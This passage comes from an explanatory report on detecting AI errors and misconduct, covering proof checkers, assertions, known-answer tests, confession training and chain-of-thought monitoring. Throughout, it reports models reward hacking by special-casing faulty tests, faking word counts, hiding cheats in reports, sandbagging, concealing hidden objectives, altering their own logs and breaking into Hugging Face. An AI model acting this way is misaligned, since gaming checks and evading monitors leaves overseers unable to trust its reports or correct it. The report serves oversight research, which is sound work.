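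On new trivia questions, the share answered rose from 20.2 to 30.9 percent, and the share of those answers that were wrong fell from 23.0 to 14.5 percent. Per 100 questions, users would have seen about 26 right answers instead of 16, and between 4 and 5 wrong ones in both cases. Terven and colleagues also tried to train the answering model itself to abstain, but found no consistent improvement.

This checker was only partly independent, since it started from the same model as the system it checked. It also had trouble with unfamiliar material. On a second collection of questions, NQ-Open, it did better than the original filter but worse than never answering.

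A checker built on another company's model would be more independent, but the two models might still make many of the same mistakes. When Moon trained OLMo 3 to abstain, the model was no better at choosing which questions to answer than a rule based on how often other models got them right. This suggests that an outside model can judge a question's difficulty about as well as the model answering it, and that different models tend to find the same questions hard. A second model may catch mistakes peculiar to the first, but it is less likely to catch a falsehood that both learned from the same web pages.

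## Can work be arranged so that errors cannot pass unnoticed?

A checking program with fixed rules isn't trained, so it can't share a model's learned mistakes the way a second AI model could. If people ask for work in a form that such a program can check, the program can flag errors that the model doesn't recognize.

Mathematics suits this approach best. A *proof checker* is a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows by fixed rules. Lean, which dates from 2013, is the one mathematicians have adopted most widely. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes the problem Lean addresses as a "trust bottleneck" because no researcher can personally check every result.

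### How a proof checker works

An author writes the theorem and its proof in Lean's programming language. Each step has to follow from definitions, axioms or earlier steps by one of Lean's rules. One rule allows the author to conclude Q from "P" and "if P, then Q." A part of Lean called the *kernel* checks the finished proof and rejects it if any step doesn't follow.

Suppose a proof replaces (*x* − *y*)² with *x*² + 2*xy* + *y*². The middle term should be −2*xy*, but a tired reader could easily miss that on page 40. The proof checker Lean requires a derivation of the equation from the rules of arithmetic, and none exists, because when *x* and *y* are both 1, the left side is 0 and the right side is 4. Lean rejects the proof at that line, however fluent the writing and whether a professor or a language model wrote it.

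An author can write "sorry" in place of a proof, but Lean then warns that the theorem depends on it. This is close to fail-stop design, since a faulty proof produces an error message instead of a theorem.

De Moura (2026), Lean's creator, stresses in *Lean* that the kernel is small and that other programs can check exported proofs. A reader who trusts the kernel doesn't have to trust the author of a million-line proof.

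### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. It withdrew three the next day. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), a sign error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI also revised 14 others, in some cases to repair a proof. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell University, told Retraction Watch he expected people to find more errors.

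Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, reports that about 45 percent of the manuscripts came with some Lean code, but the three withdrawn ones did not. So Lean had not checked the faulty argument. A complete Lean proof would have exposed the error, because Lean would have rejected the faulty step. Han's *AI Writes Nearly a Million Lines of Code* (2026), a Chinese newspaper report, reports that an AI system at Tsinghua University found wrong signs and subscripts when it translated classic proofs into checkable code. Human readers tend to skip over such slips or correct them in their heads.

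The withdrawals alone are weak evidence that the checked papers are more reliable. One error caused all three, and about 55 percent of the manuscripts had no Lean code, so even if checking made no difference, the error would more likely than not have been in an unchecked manuscript. The way the checker works is a better reason to trust a checked proof.

A paper can also come with Lean code that doesn't prove its main result. Xena found that for about 38 of 290 theorems with Lean code, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but its code proves only a corollary. OpenAI never claimed otherwise, but a reader who sees "checked in Lean" might assume the check covers the main result.

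Four days after the release, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) wrote in *On mass-produced math* that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. A month later, Xena reported that nobody had systematically run the necessary tests on many of the papers, though it gave no reason to expect failures.

Somebody also has to run the checker. When Anthropic produced 13 million lines of Lean code for a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, it asked the Xena post's author to look at them. The author's computer ran out of memory, and he or she would not vouch for the proof until Anthropic provided a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

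### What does a proof about software guarantee?

Programmers can prove theorems about software too, but it used to take years of expert work. Anthropic and its partner Theorem report in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) that Claude proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries.

The project started from the libraries' existing *fuzz tests*, small programs that feed a library large numbers of generated inputs and check for crashes. A fuzz test can try only a tiny share of the possible inputs, since the number of inputs under 64 megabytes has more than 150 million digits. Claude instead proved that no input under that size could make the test program crash.

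EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that each no-crash proof covers only one test program running in a mathematical model of Linux and a RISC-V processor.

| The proof covers | The proof leaves out |
|---|---|
| Every input under 64 megabytes | Larger inputs |
| The library code that the test program runs | Functions that the test program never calls |
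| Crashes, memory errors and failed internal checks | Wrong results that cause none of these |
| The modeled processor and operating system | Faults in real hardware, and versions compiled for other chips |

A library for reading images could therefore turn every picture upside down and still satisfy the theorem. Some proofs guarantee more. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) cites the proof for seL4, the core of an operating system, which shows that about 8,700 lines of code do exactly what their specification requires.

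Most personal computers and servers use x86 chips instead of RISC-V. A week after Anthropic's announcement, *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presented a proof that covers a Linux program on an x86 chip from start to finish.

Trying to prove a program safe can reveal bugs, because a proof that no input causes a crash can't succeed if one does. According to *Anthropic Develops a Technique for Formal Verification of Existing Software* (2026), published on the Russian site OpenNET, Claude found hundreds of errors that fuzz tests had missed and prepared fixes for them. The proofs came to about 180 million lines. A program of 18,000 machine instructions needed about 600,000 lines of proof, or about 33 per instruction.

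A verified program can still fail because of the software it runs on. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (kirancodes.me) describes a fuzz test of a verified compression program. The test found a memory error in Lean's runtime, which the program needs to run but the proof didn't cover.

### Proving the wrong thing

A *specification* is a precise statement of what a program or proof has to achieve. The checker enforces only what the specification requires. Suppose someone wants a program that sorts lists and specifies it like this:

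For every input list, the output list is in ascending order.

A program that always returns an empty list meets this specification, because an empty list is never out of order. The checker therefore correctly accepts a proof that the program meets it. The author needs to add that the output contains the same items as the input, each the same number of times, so that the only valid output for 3, 1, 2 is 1, 2, 3.

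A wrong specification is easier to notice when it can't be proved. Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is 3 or more. Xena gives a version in Lean that covers all natural numbers, which in Lean include zero, so it is false because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts the statement but will reject every attempt to prove it, so the author may discover the mistake. If a mistake instead makes a statement too easy to prove, the proof succeeds without any warning.

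Tolmach and Klaus give an example from research by Cornish and colleagues, who gave an AI translator a deliberately wrong piece of reasoning: if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51. The right answer is 9 × 5 = 45. The translator wrote the claim in Lean but made *x* a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, since the powers of 3 are 1, 3, 9 and so on. Anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the false claim became provable.

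Such mistakes are common when AI writes the specification. Tolmach and Klaus cite an agent whose graduate-level statements compiled 89.5 percent of the time but were faithful to the original only 60.5 percent of the time, so roughly a third of those that compiled meant something else. Training could make this worse, because a model rewarded whenever its proof succeeds can get the reward by weakening the statement.

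The simplest remedy is for people to settle the statement before a model tries to prove it. On Lean's AI formalization leaderboard, for example, reviewers first approve each problem, and software then checks the submitted proofs.

Review is harder when the statement is long. In October 2026 the company Axiom Math announced a checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, one of the longest proofs in mathematics. According to Xena, about 5,600 lines of definitions determine what its statement means, and the post's author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions for the hardest groups. The best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom proved it, since a slip in the definitions could easily have made it false. Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues warn in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (2026) that a badly run rush to translate mathematics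 into code would probably do lasting damage.

### Assertions that stop a program

Most work can't be proved correct, because nobody can write down exactly what a correct result would be. But people can usually state some conditions the result must meet. An *assertion* is a line of code that checks one of these conditions and stops the program if it is false.

A program that needs today's exchange rate might assert that the rate has today's date and is within 10 percent of yesterday's. Either check could stop a program that silently used a rate of 1 when the rate service was down. The second would miss the error if the true rate were close to 1, so it helps to have both.

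An assertion catches only violations of rules that someone wrote down. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) explains that logic bugs break a program's implicit rules and rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect. AI can help make such rules explicit. In an earlier project, Anthropic had an agent infer general properties that code should have and then test whether the code had them. The agent found bugs in NumPy, SciPy and Pandas, three widely used Python packages.

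A 2025 bug in Anthropic's software broke a simple rule by dropping the most probable token. Theorem's *Systematically generating tests that would have caught Anthropic's top‑K bug* presents a way to test for such rare faults. Random testing needs about three million tries for a 95 percent chance of hitting a bug that affects one input in a million, and three billion for one that affects one in a billion. Theorem says the computing its method needs grows with the logarithm of the rarity, so finding the second bug would take only about 1.5 times as much computing as finding the first. However, Theorem already knew which bug it was looking for, and engineers who don't know still have to think of the right rule to test.

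Assertions can also check an agent's reports. In Smyth and colleagues' experiment, software could have compared each report with the log of opened files and automatically rejected every incomplete review. Even agents that covered every file missed some of the planted defects, so passing this check would not have guaranteed a good review. If developers trained agents to pass it, the agents might learn to open every file but read only one line of each.

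The main drawback of an assertion is that it stops work, sometimes for no good reason. Stopping may be a nuisance in a billing program but a disaster in an aircraft, unless someone or something else can take over. The Tsinghua system pauses when it finds doubtful material and hands it to a person, which is reasonable for a project that lasts months. An agent that can edit a program can also delete its assertions, so the important ones belong in software that the agent can't change.

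### Known-answer tests

Medical laboratories regularly run samples of known concentration through their instruments. If an instrument gives the wrong value, the staff know it is faulty even before they know the cause. The operator of an AI system can do the same by mixing questions with known answers into the system's ordinary work. Such *known-answer tests* can catch faults that nobody foresaw, as long as the faults affect the answers to the test questions.

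The questions should be ones that a healthy system almost always gets right. Even a few errors then stand out, whereas chance variation in the score on hard questions can hide a small fault. If Anthropic's routing bug had made every affected answer wrong, 500 easy questions would have produced four errors on average at the initial rate of 0.8 percent of answers affected, with a 98 percent chance of at least one error. At the peak rate of 16 percent, 18 questions would have been enough for a 95 percent chance.

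These figures are optimistic because Claude often recovered from the bug's effects. Finding questions that a model never misses also takes work, as the results of *Humanity's First Exam* suggest. The test questions have to go through the same servers as customers' requests, or the test won't detect faults like this one.

A known-answer test is like replacing a respirator cartridge on a schedule, since neither depends on someone noticing a warning. But replacing the cartridge removes any problem with it, while a test only finds a problem that someone still has to fix. A cartridge also fills up gradually, so an employer can estimate how long it will last, whereas an AI service can go wrong within minutes of a software update. Its operator should therefore test it after every change as well as at regular intervals.

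Testing more often limits how long a fault can go unnoticed, but it costs more. Asking 500 questions every hour adds 12,000 requests a day, which is trivial for a large company but could be expensive for a small one. The tests are also better at finding degraded behavior than misaligned behavior, because a model that recognizes a test can behave well during it and misbehave the rest of the time.

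### Comparing independent runs

If nobody knows the right answer, an operator can have the same job done twice and compare the results. If they disagree, at least one result is wrong. This method works well for numbers and other results that software can easily compare, but less well for essays. Doing the job twice at least doubles the cost, and someone has to settle the disagreements.

Comparing two runs can't catch errors that both share, and many wrong answers passed Kalai and colleagues' consistency check for this reason. Runs that work in different ways should share fewer errors. Tolmach and Klaus suggest running a program and its formal model on the same inputs, which catches, with little effort, some of the mistakes an AI makes when it translates one into the other.

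Lean users can run a proof through a second, separately written checker. This mattered in July 2026, when Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a well-known claim about whole numbers. The proof was invalid and exploited a bug in Lean's kernel. According to skybrian's excerpts from *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, the developers released a fix an hour after receiving the bug report.

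According to Lean's release notes for version 4.32.2 (2026), a second checker, nanoda, didn't have this bug. But it had a different one, and Kumar showed that a single proof could exploit both. A proof containing an honest mistake is very unlikely to do so, but a model rewarded for any proof the checkers accept has a reason to look for one that does. AI can also help find such bugs before they are exploited. Lean's notes for version 4.34.0 (2026) report fixes for three problems that AI testing had found in the kernel.

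### Alarms for a missing signal

Railways have long used alarms that go off when an electric current stops. A weak current runs through a section of track, and the signal shows green only while the current reaches a relay at the other end. A train on the track diverts the current, and the signal turns red. A broken rail, a cut wire or a dead battery usually has the same effect, so engineers don't have to predict which fault will occur.

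This design avoids the ambiguous silence of the stall warning on Air France flight 447. It would also have exposed the disconnected gas detectors at Watson Grinding as soon as their signals stopped. Managers there had known about the disconnection for years, though, so another alarm might not have made them fix it.

The software that carries out an AI agent's commands could require a recent "all is well" message from a monitor. If the monitor crashes or loses access to the agent's logs, the messages stop, and so does the agent. The messages must come from software that the agent can't control, or the agent could send them itself.

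Lost messages cause false alarms. If a monitor sends a message every 10 seconds and one in 1,000 gets lost at random, an alarm that reacts to a single missing message will go off by accident about nine times a day. An alarm that waits for three missing messages in a row will do so about once in 300 years, and it will react only 20 seconds later. Real networks tend to lose several messages at once, so the three-message alarm would go off by accident more often than this.

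A monitor can also keep reporting that all is well when it can no longer detect misbehavior. The operator can guard against this by regularly giving the monitor a planted example of misbehavior and stopping the agent if the monitor doesn't flag it.

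## Can a model be trained to report its own misconduct?

Assertions and known-answer tests check a system from the outside. But a model that takes a shortcut may already have the information its overseers need, because it has read the instructions and written the answer that breaks them. In December 2025, OpenAI presented a way to train a model to disclose this in a *confession*, a separate report on whether it followed its instructions. Training rewards the confession only for honesty.

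### How confession training works

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes the method, which the company tried on a version of its model GPT-5 Thinking.

1. The model answers a request as usual, and a grader rewards the answer for correctness, style, helpfulness, safety and so on.
2. A system message, which comes from the operator rather than the user, asks for a confession.
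3. The model lists every explicit or implied instruction that its answer should have followed. It says whether the answer followed each one, gives its evidence, and notes anything that was unclear.
4. A separate judge model scores the confession for completeness and accuracy.
5. The training algorithm applies this score only to the confession. It never affects the reward for the answer.

A model that cheated keeps its reward for cheating and can earn a second reward by admitting it. According to the ML Safety Newsletter, OpenAI used this procedure in 25 percent of the training and kept those examples separate from the ones used to train the model's answers.

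The judge can only assess how well the evidence supports the confession, because it has no definitive information about whether the answer broke a rule. If OpenAI had that information, it could penalize the answer directly.

In OpenAI's main example, a user asked for a letter from a famous chef trying a new sport, with sentences alternating between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote in its reasoning that exact counts were hard and that it should approximate. It then put "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence, which could fool a grader that didn't count the words. In the published English translation, one sentence labeled "(12)" has 20 words. When asked for a confession, the model reported that it had described the sport as requested but had not kept to the word counts.

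### What does 4.4 percent measure?

OpenAI tested the trained model on 12 sets of tasks designed to provoke misbehavior. One required a program that ran in essentially zero seconds, according to *Teaching Models to Tell the Truth*, an article from DeepLearning.AI. In 11 of the 12 sets, the model confessed to at least half of its violations.

The company's headline figure is that the model broke its instructions without confessing in only 4.4 percent of cases. This is a share of all cases, including those in which the model did nothing wrong. Quartz misreported it as the share of violations that the model did not confess. That share was much higher, since Particle News reports an average confession rate of 74.3 percent.

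Both figures can be right, as an example with invented counts shows. Suppose 170 of 1,000 answers violate the instructions and the model confesses to 126 of them. The 44 unconfessed violations are 4.4 percent of all answers but 26 percent of violations.

Anyone who relies on confessions as a warning needs the second number, since the first can look good simply because a model rarely misbehaves. A model that broke its instructions in 17 of 1,000 answers and never confessed would score 1.7 percent on the first number, better than OpenAI's model.

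False alarms matter too. On five tests of whether the model made things up, the average results were:

| | Confessed | Did not confess |
|---|---|---|
| Made something up | 39.2% | 2.9% |
| Did not make anything up | 11.0% | 42.2% |

The model confessed to about 93 percent of its fabrications, but it also falsely confessed after about one in five sound answers. These rates are approximate because the published shares add up to only 95.3 percent. Fabrications should be rarer in ordinary use than in tests designed to provoke them. If 20 of 1,000 answers contained fabrications and the same rates applied, an overseer would receive about 19 true confessions and 200 false ones, and might soon stop reading them.

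### How much does the training add?

Some models admit misconduct when asked, even without confession training. *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares OpenAI's model before and after a newer round of training. The training made little difference when the model had behaved well. When it had misbehaved, the model was more likely before training to write that it was unsure whether it had, and after training it more often named the instruction it had broken. This makes the reports more useful, but the model may have become more thorough rather than more honest.

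Results got worse on one test, in which the model learned that OpenAI would not deploy it if it scored above 50 percent. This gave it a reason to underperform on purpose, or *sandbag*. After training, it often admitted to submitting wrong answers without saying that it had done so to stay below the limit. An overseer could easily take such a confession as a sign of low ability, which is the impression sandbagging creates anyway.

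In later experiments in *Truthgate*, three of Anthropic's Claude 5.5 models worked on coding tasks with faulty tests that no correct program could pass. In 55 runs, a model passed anyway by adding a special case to its code. When asked for a final report on what it had changed, why, and anything the user should know, the model named the special case all 55 times. Before being asked, Sonnet and Opus had disclosed none of their 52 cheats, but they had mostly written no text to the user, so they hadn't made false claims either.

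Other companies' models disclosed less. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (Ozer and Nti, 2026) tested seven models on small programming tasks in which one of five tests contradicted the specification. Each agent had to submit a report with its work. Two Claude models never cheated. The other five cheated in 467 episodes, and in 97 percent of these the agent's reasoning showed that it had recognized the contradiction.

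| Model | Cheating episodes | Explained the conflict clearly | Recognized the conflict but did not disclose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 83 | 84% | 0% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 83 | 36% | 19% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 78 | 29% | 17% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 103 | 18% | 31% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 120 | 0% | 82% |

Many of the remaining reports disclosed part of the truth in neutral language, such as calling the special case a "compatibility value." Others said all the tests passed, which was true but hid the problem. The percentages come from two AI judges and count only cases where both agreed.

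The two studies used different models and asked for reports in different ways, so they can't show whether Gemini would have admitted its cheating if asked directly. They do show that an operator can't assume a model will volunteer that it cheated. A standard request for a report after every task takes little effort, and confession training could help most with models that still hide things when asked.

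### Is honesty the easier course?

The judge that scores a confession can be fooled, just like the grader that scores the answer. Barak and colleagues expect confessions to be honest anyway, because telling the truth is usually easier than inventing a convincing lie.

They give the example of a hard programming task. An honest attempt has a 10 percent chance of passing the tests, and a cheat has a 50 percent chance of fooling the grader, so training favors the cheat. The model then has to write a confession. A denial might fool the judge half the time too, but an honest confession can point to the line of code that does the cheating. If the judge accepts that evidence more than half the time, honesty earns the higher average reward. In general, training favors an honest confession when

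P(judge accepts a true confession) > P(judge accepts a false denial).

The judge's task also becomes easier, since checking one specific admission takes less work than searching a whole answer for faults.

OpenAI tested the argument with a deliberately weak judge that was bad at counting words. The model learned to fool it with false labels like those in the chef's letter. OpenAI's announcement says the answers looked more accurate to the judge while their true accuracy fell. Barak and colleagues describe the decline a little differently, as a fall in the judge's ability to detect violations. The same judge scored the confessions, but they became more honest, and by the end the model admitted nearly all its violations.

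This is good evidence that confessions can improve even when the judge is easy to fool. But word counts are a favorable case, because even a judge that counts poorly can check one sentence once a confession points to it. OpenAI also didn't run a comparison in which confessions went unrewarded, so some of the improvement might have happened anyway.

The argument fails when misconduct is hard to explain. Suppose an agent has skewed a long statistical analysis so subtly that the judge would detect a false denial only 2 percent of the time. An honest confession would be technical, and the judge would misunderstand it and mark it wrong 10 percent of the time. In this invented example, a denial succeeds 98 percent of the time and an honest confession 90 percent, so training would reinforce denial.

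A model could also admit to a minor fault and leave out a serious one. A judge that missed the serious fault would consider the confession complete and give it full marks. The case for honesty is therefore strongest for blatant cheating, which other checks might well catch, and weakest for subtle misconduct that only the model could point out.

Developers can help the judge spot incomplete confessions by giving it more time or better tools than the model had. They can also set tasks with a known opportunity to cheat, so that the judge can check whether a confession is complete. Training on these tasks helps in real work only if the honesty carries over to tasks where nobody knows what the model should confess.

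### Practicing on simple mistakes

In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2026) used a different method, *self-report fine-tuning*, to train GPT-4.1 to admit mistakes on high-school questions. They then tested whether it would reveal a secret objective, and the results suggest that honesty can carry over surprisingly far beyond the training task.

The training data consisted of 770 short conversations, two for each of 385 questions in 12 subjects. The model answered the question correctly in one conversation and falsely in the other. In both, the user then asked whether the answer was true, and the model replied honestly.

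In the tests, the researchers gave the model an ordinary job, a hidden objective, and strict instructions to keep the objective secret. In one task, the model booked flights for conference visitors while secretly favoring American Airlines, even though its flights cost far more. In another, it worked as a tutor while secretly trying to send the user a suspicious link. The tasks took between 20 and 150 turns, and the training examples contained nothing like them.

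Afterwards, the researchers asked the model whether it had hidden goals. They scored its answers with F1, a measure that combines *recall*, the share of hidden objectives it admitted, with *precision*, the share of its admissions that were true:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

For example, a model that admitted 96 percent of its hidden objectives and never made a false admission would score about 0.98. Before the training, GPT-4.1 scored 0 because it always denied having a hidden objective. It averaged 0.98 afterward. Further questions then drew out 28 to 100 percent of the objective's details, depending on the task, compared with none before. False admissions were rare, at 0 to 1 percent.

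The training didn't make the model behave better. It pursued its hidden objectives about as successfully as before and was just as good at evading a separate monitor. It also admitted to objectives it had failed to achieve, so an admission showed what the operator had told it to do but not whether it had done it.

When Li and colleagues supplied the false answers and trained the model only to admit them, later questioning drew out none of the hidden details. They think the model also has to learn to give the false answers. In a separate check, training it only to give false answers cut the accuracy of its admissions from 99 to 72 percent. Practicing honesty can correct a fault in a less truthful model, but it has little to teach one that is already honest. If this is right, developers will gain little from confession training on tasks where the model would have told the truth anyway.

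As a side effect, GPT-4.1 followed the operator less often when a user's request conflicted with the operator's instructions (61 percent of the time, down from 72 percent). Revealing the secret also meant disobeying the operator, so part of the apparent honesty may have been disobedience. Li and colleagues doubt that this was the main cause.

### Reporting while it happens

Confessions come after the work is finished, which may be too late if an agent has already deleted a database or sent a confidential file. In *Training agents to self-report misbehavior*, Lee, Chen and Korbak (2026) instead trained agents to raise an alarm the moment they misbehave.

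The researchers had agents pursue a hidden side task in 45 artificial workplaces, which produced about 400 pairs of examples per model. They inserted a command reporting the misbehavior next to each action that served the side task, then trained the model on the result. This makes reporting a habit that accompanies such actions, much as the odorant added to natural gas accompanies a leak. The method doesn't try to change the model's goals or make it generally honest.

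Lee and colleagues measured how often an agent completed its side task undetected in 15 new environments. The rate fell from 56 to 6 percent for GPT-4.1, from 41 to 9 percent for Gemini 2.0 Flash, and from 33 to 14 percent for GPT-4.1 mini. They observed almost no false reports during innocent work.

A separate GPT-4.1 monitor, which watched the agents' actions and raised false alarms 5 percent of the time, missed 38 to 46 percent of the misbehavior that the agents reported. It did as well as the agents' reports or better when a single action looked suspicious, such as downloading malware, but it had trouble with acts that looked normal individually, such as choosing an expensive flight. Using both methods makes sense because they tend to miss different misbehavior.

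In the main tests, the agents misbehaved because they were instructed to. Lee and colleagues also tried scenarios without such instructions, in which an agent managing a company's email learns that an executive wants to replace it and could stop him, for example by leaking confidential information. The training carried over to these scenarios, and more training examples led to less undetected misbehavior. But all three models were well behind the best models of late 2026, and the scenarios still gave them an obvious temptation.

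### Errors the model doesn't know about

A model can't honestly report a mistake it hasn't detected. OpenAI found that almost all of a model's failures to confess came from real confusion, either because the instructions were ambiguous or because the model hadn't detected its mistake. This is reassuring about the model's honesty, but the user still gets no warning. For example, a model that has learned a popular myth as fact will report that its answer was accurate.

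Reward hacking can go unrecognized too. *BAITBENCH* (2026) planted optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks and examined 681 runs in which agents took them. In 59.3 percent of these runs, the agent identified the shortcut or questioned the method's validity in its writing. In most of those, 42.7 percent of all runs, the agent presented the shortcut as a successful strategy. In the remaining 40.7 percent of runs, the agent's writing showed no specific awareness of the problem, though many of these agents raised general concerns about whether their results would hold up on new data.

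An agent may have recognized the shortcut without writing about it, so the 40.7 percent figure does not directly measure ignorance. But the contrast with Ozer and Nti's 97 percent is large. In their tasks, one of only five tests openly contradicted the specification, which is hard to overlook. A flaw in how an experiment splits its data is much easier to miss, even for people.

Developers might try to solve this by training a model to admit errors that they know about but it doesn't. Li and colleagues' results suggest that this could backfire. They collected difficult exam questions that GPT-4.1 consistently got wrong, usually with the same answer each time, which suggested that it believed the answer. Training it to call these answers false removed most of the improvement on hidden objectives, while training it to call them true, in line with its apparent belief, restored much of it. Rewarding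 a model for admissions it has no reason to believe may teach it to report whatever it guesses the judge will reward.

Confessions are therefore a poor way to detect degraded behavior. Claude Code, for example, could hardly have reported the bug that was deleting its older reasoning. Outside checks work better for such faults because they don't depend on what the model can recognize.

The form of a confession also limits what people can learn from it, because the model goes through a list of instructions and says whether it followed them. Barak and colleagues point out that a model might answer the questions people ask and never mention a problem nobody thought to ask about. They see the chain of thought as a useful complement because it has no fixed list of topics.

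### Models with goals of their own

In Li and colleagues' tests, the model could read the hidden objective in its instructions. A goal acquired in training is instead spread across the weights, and the model may pursue it without being able to describe it.

Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, tested whether models can describe behavior they learned in training. They made hundreds of copies of an open model and trained each one to have a known habit, such as downplaying fire risks. Then they trained one small set of extra weights, the *introspection adapter*, that makes any of these copies describe its habit when asked.

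Others had given 56 models hidden behaviors and trained the models not to admit them. The researchers attached the adapter to these models, and an AI investigator using it identified the hidden behavior 59 percent of the time, compared with 53 percent using the next-best tool. In a different family of smaller models, the adapter's accuracy on new habits rose with model size, from 37.7 percent for the smallest model to 77.3 percent for one about 23 times larger. Without the adapter, the larger models described their habits no better than the small ones did.

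A harder case was a model that other researchers had trained to exploit an automated grader's biases and conceal this. Over 100 questions, it reported 2 of 52 such behaviors without the adapter and 16 with it, including one it had learned without direct training. It never reported the goal behind all of them, which was to get high scores from the grader, so an overseer would have learned about several odd behaviors without knowing what connected them.

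The adapter also works less well on behaviors the model already had before the adapter was trained. When Shenoy and colleagues added a hidden behavior after training the adapter, the model described it in 22 to 26 percent of its answers. When the behavior was already present, the rate dropped to between 8 and 10 percent. If a problem in a developer's newest model arose during the main training, the developer has no earlier version without the problem on which to train the adapter.

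When a model hides a habit, a weaker copy of it may be more likely to admit it. In *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities*, Prasanna, Tay and Westover (2026) found that models trained to hide a habit admitted it in 4 to 22 percent of answers, depending on the prompt, while models trained to imitate them did so in 16 to 65 percent.

In all these experiments, the researchers had planted the models' secrets, so they knew what an honest answer would be. A model that had developed its own goal would have a stronger reason to lie than one following a one-line instruction to keep a secret, if it understood that admitting the goal would lead its developers to retrain it. It might also confess whenever it suspected a test and lie otherwise.

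Barak and colleagues want to ask for confessions from time to time throughout a model's ordinary training, not only in special safety exercises, so that the request itself doesn't reveal a test. The judge scoring a confession doesn't need to know the right answer, so developers can do this with almost any task. The model might still use other clues to tell training from real use, where confessing earns no reward.

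Honest reporting might survive as a habit even without the reward, as Lee and colleagues hope their alarm will. Nobody can tell yet from OpenAI's results, because the company used relatively little computing power and data, and it calls the work a proof of concept. More training could strengthen the habit, but it would also give the model more practice at working out what the judge will believe.

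## Does misconduct show in a model's reasoning or internal activity?

A chain of thought is part of how a model does its work, unlike a confession, which can leave something out without changing what the model did. If a model can't carry out a plan without writing it down, people can read the plan. The calculations inside the model are tied even more closely to what it does, but they are much harder to read.

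A *chain-of-thought monitor* is an automated system, often another language model, that reads a model's reasoning and flags anything suspicious. The developer can then block the action, replace it with a safer one or investigate. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) reports that models often write things like "Let's hack" or "Let's sabotage" in their reasoning before they exploit flaws in their rewards or manipulate data.

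Such a monitor might have prevented a real attack. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's current monitor wasn't running at the time, but the company estimates that it would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in (quoted in Henry, 2026, *Unread, Not Unreadable*).

The agents had also looked into how to edit or delete the records of their own work, because they believed a grader would read them. A monitor is only useful if it reads a record that the agent can't change, and METR, an independent evaluator, found successful alterations in about 7 percent of the records it checked. The alterations were all small, but METR couldn't rule out that it had missed better ones.

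### When a plan has to pass through text

Korbak and colleagues argue that a model can't do some tasks without writing out part of its reasoning. Their argument depends on the *transformer*, the design that nearly all leading language models use.

1. To produce each token, a transformer passes information through a fixed number of layers.
2. During this calculation, information moves only from earlier layers to later ones.
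3. A result from the last layers can get back to the first layers only if the model writes it down as a token and then reads that token as input.
4. A long enough series of steps, each depending on the one before, therefore has to pass through the written text.

Suppose a model has 100 layers and each layer can carry out one step. A task with 1,000 such steps takes ten passes through the layers, so the model has to write down an intermediate result at least nine times.

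This guarantees some text, but people might not be able to understand it. A model could in principle use ordinary words as a private code. In practice, models first learn to write by imitating human text, and they tend to use words in their reasoning much as people do.

The argument works best for misconduct that needs long planning, such as a cyberattack that has to avoid detection at every stage. An agent can delete a file or recommend its maker's products without working anything out. Even on a hard task, a model might write out only the innocent part of its reasoning and do the incriminating part internally if it is short enough.

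Models also tend to write out reasoning they don't need for the task. A monitor can catch misconduct in this reasoning too, but the tendency could disappear without making the model worse at its tasks. The misconduct would then continue without the signal, as gas keeps flowing after its odorant has faded. Korbak and colleagues concede that nobody knows how much of the evidence for chain-of-thought monitoring comes from reasoning that models need and how much comes from this tendency.

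A new design, the *looped transformer*, could also reduce how much a model needs to write. It sends information through the same layers several times before writing each token. With four passes per token, the model in the example would need to write down only two intermediate results instead of nine. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) cites press reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has a design of this kind, though OpenAI hasn't categorically confirmed it. Researchers have also built experimental models that reason entirely in internal states, but no company has confirmed using that approach in a leading model.

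### Monitorability and faithfulness

*Monitorability* is how well an observer can detect misbehavior from what a system exposes, such as its chain of thought. *Faithfulness* is whether the written reasoning reflects the real cause of the answer. A chain of thought can have either property without the other.

Suppose an agent has learned in training that changing tests earns high scores. It writes, "These tests look outdated, so I'll change them." The stated reason is false, so the reasoning is unfaithful, but a monitor can still see what the agent is about to do. Another model might record its real reasons in a shorthand that no monitor can interpret, which would make its reasoning faithful but useless as a warning.

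Unfaithful reasoning is a bigger problem when the model's reason for an action is what makes it misconduct. If a model rejects a job applicant because of their name but writes only about their qualifications, a monitor may find nothing to flag.

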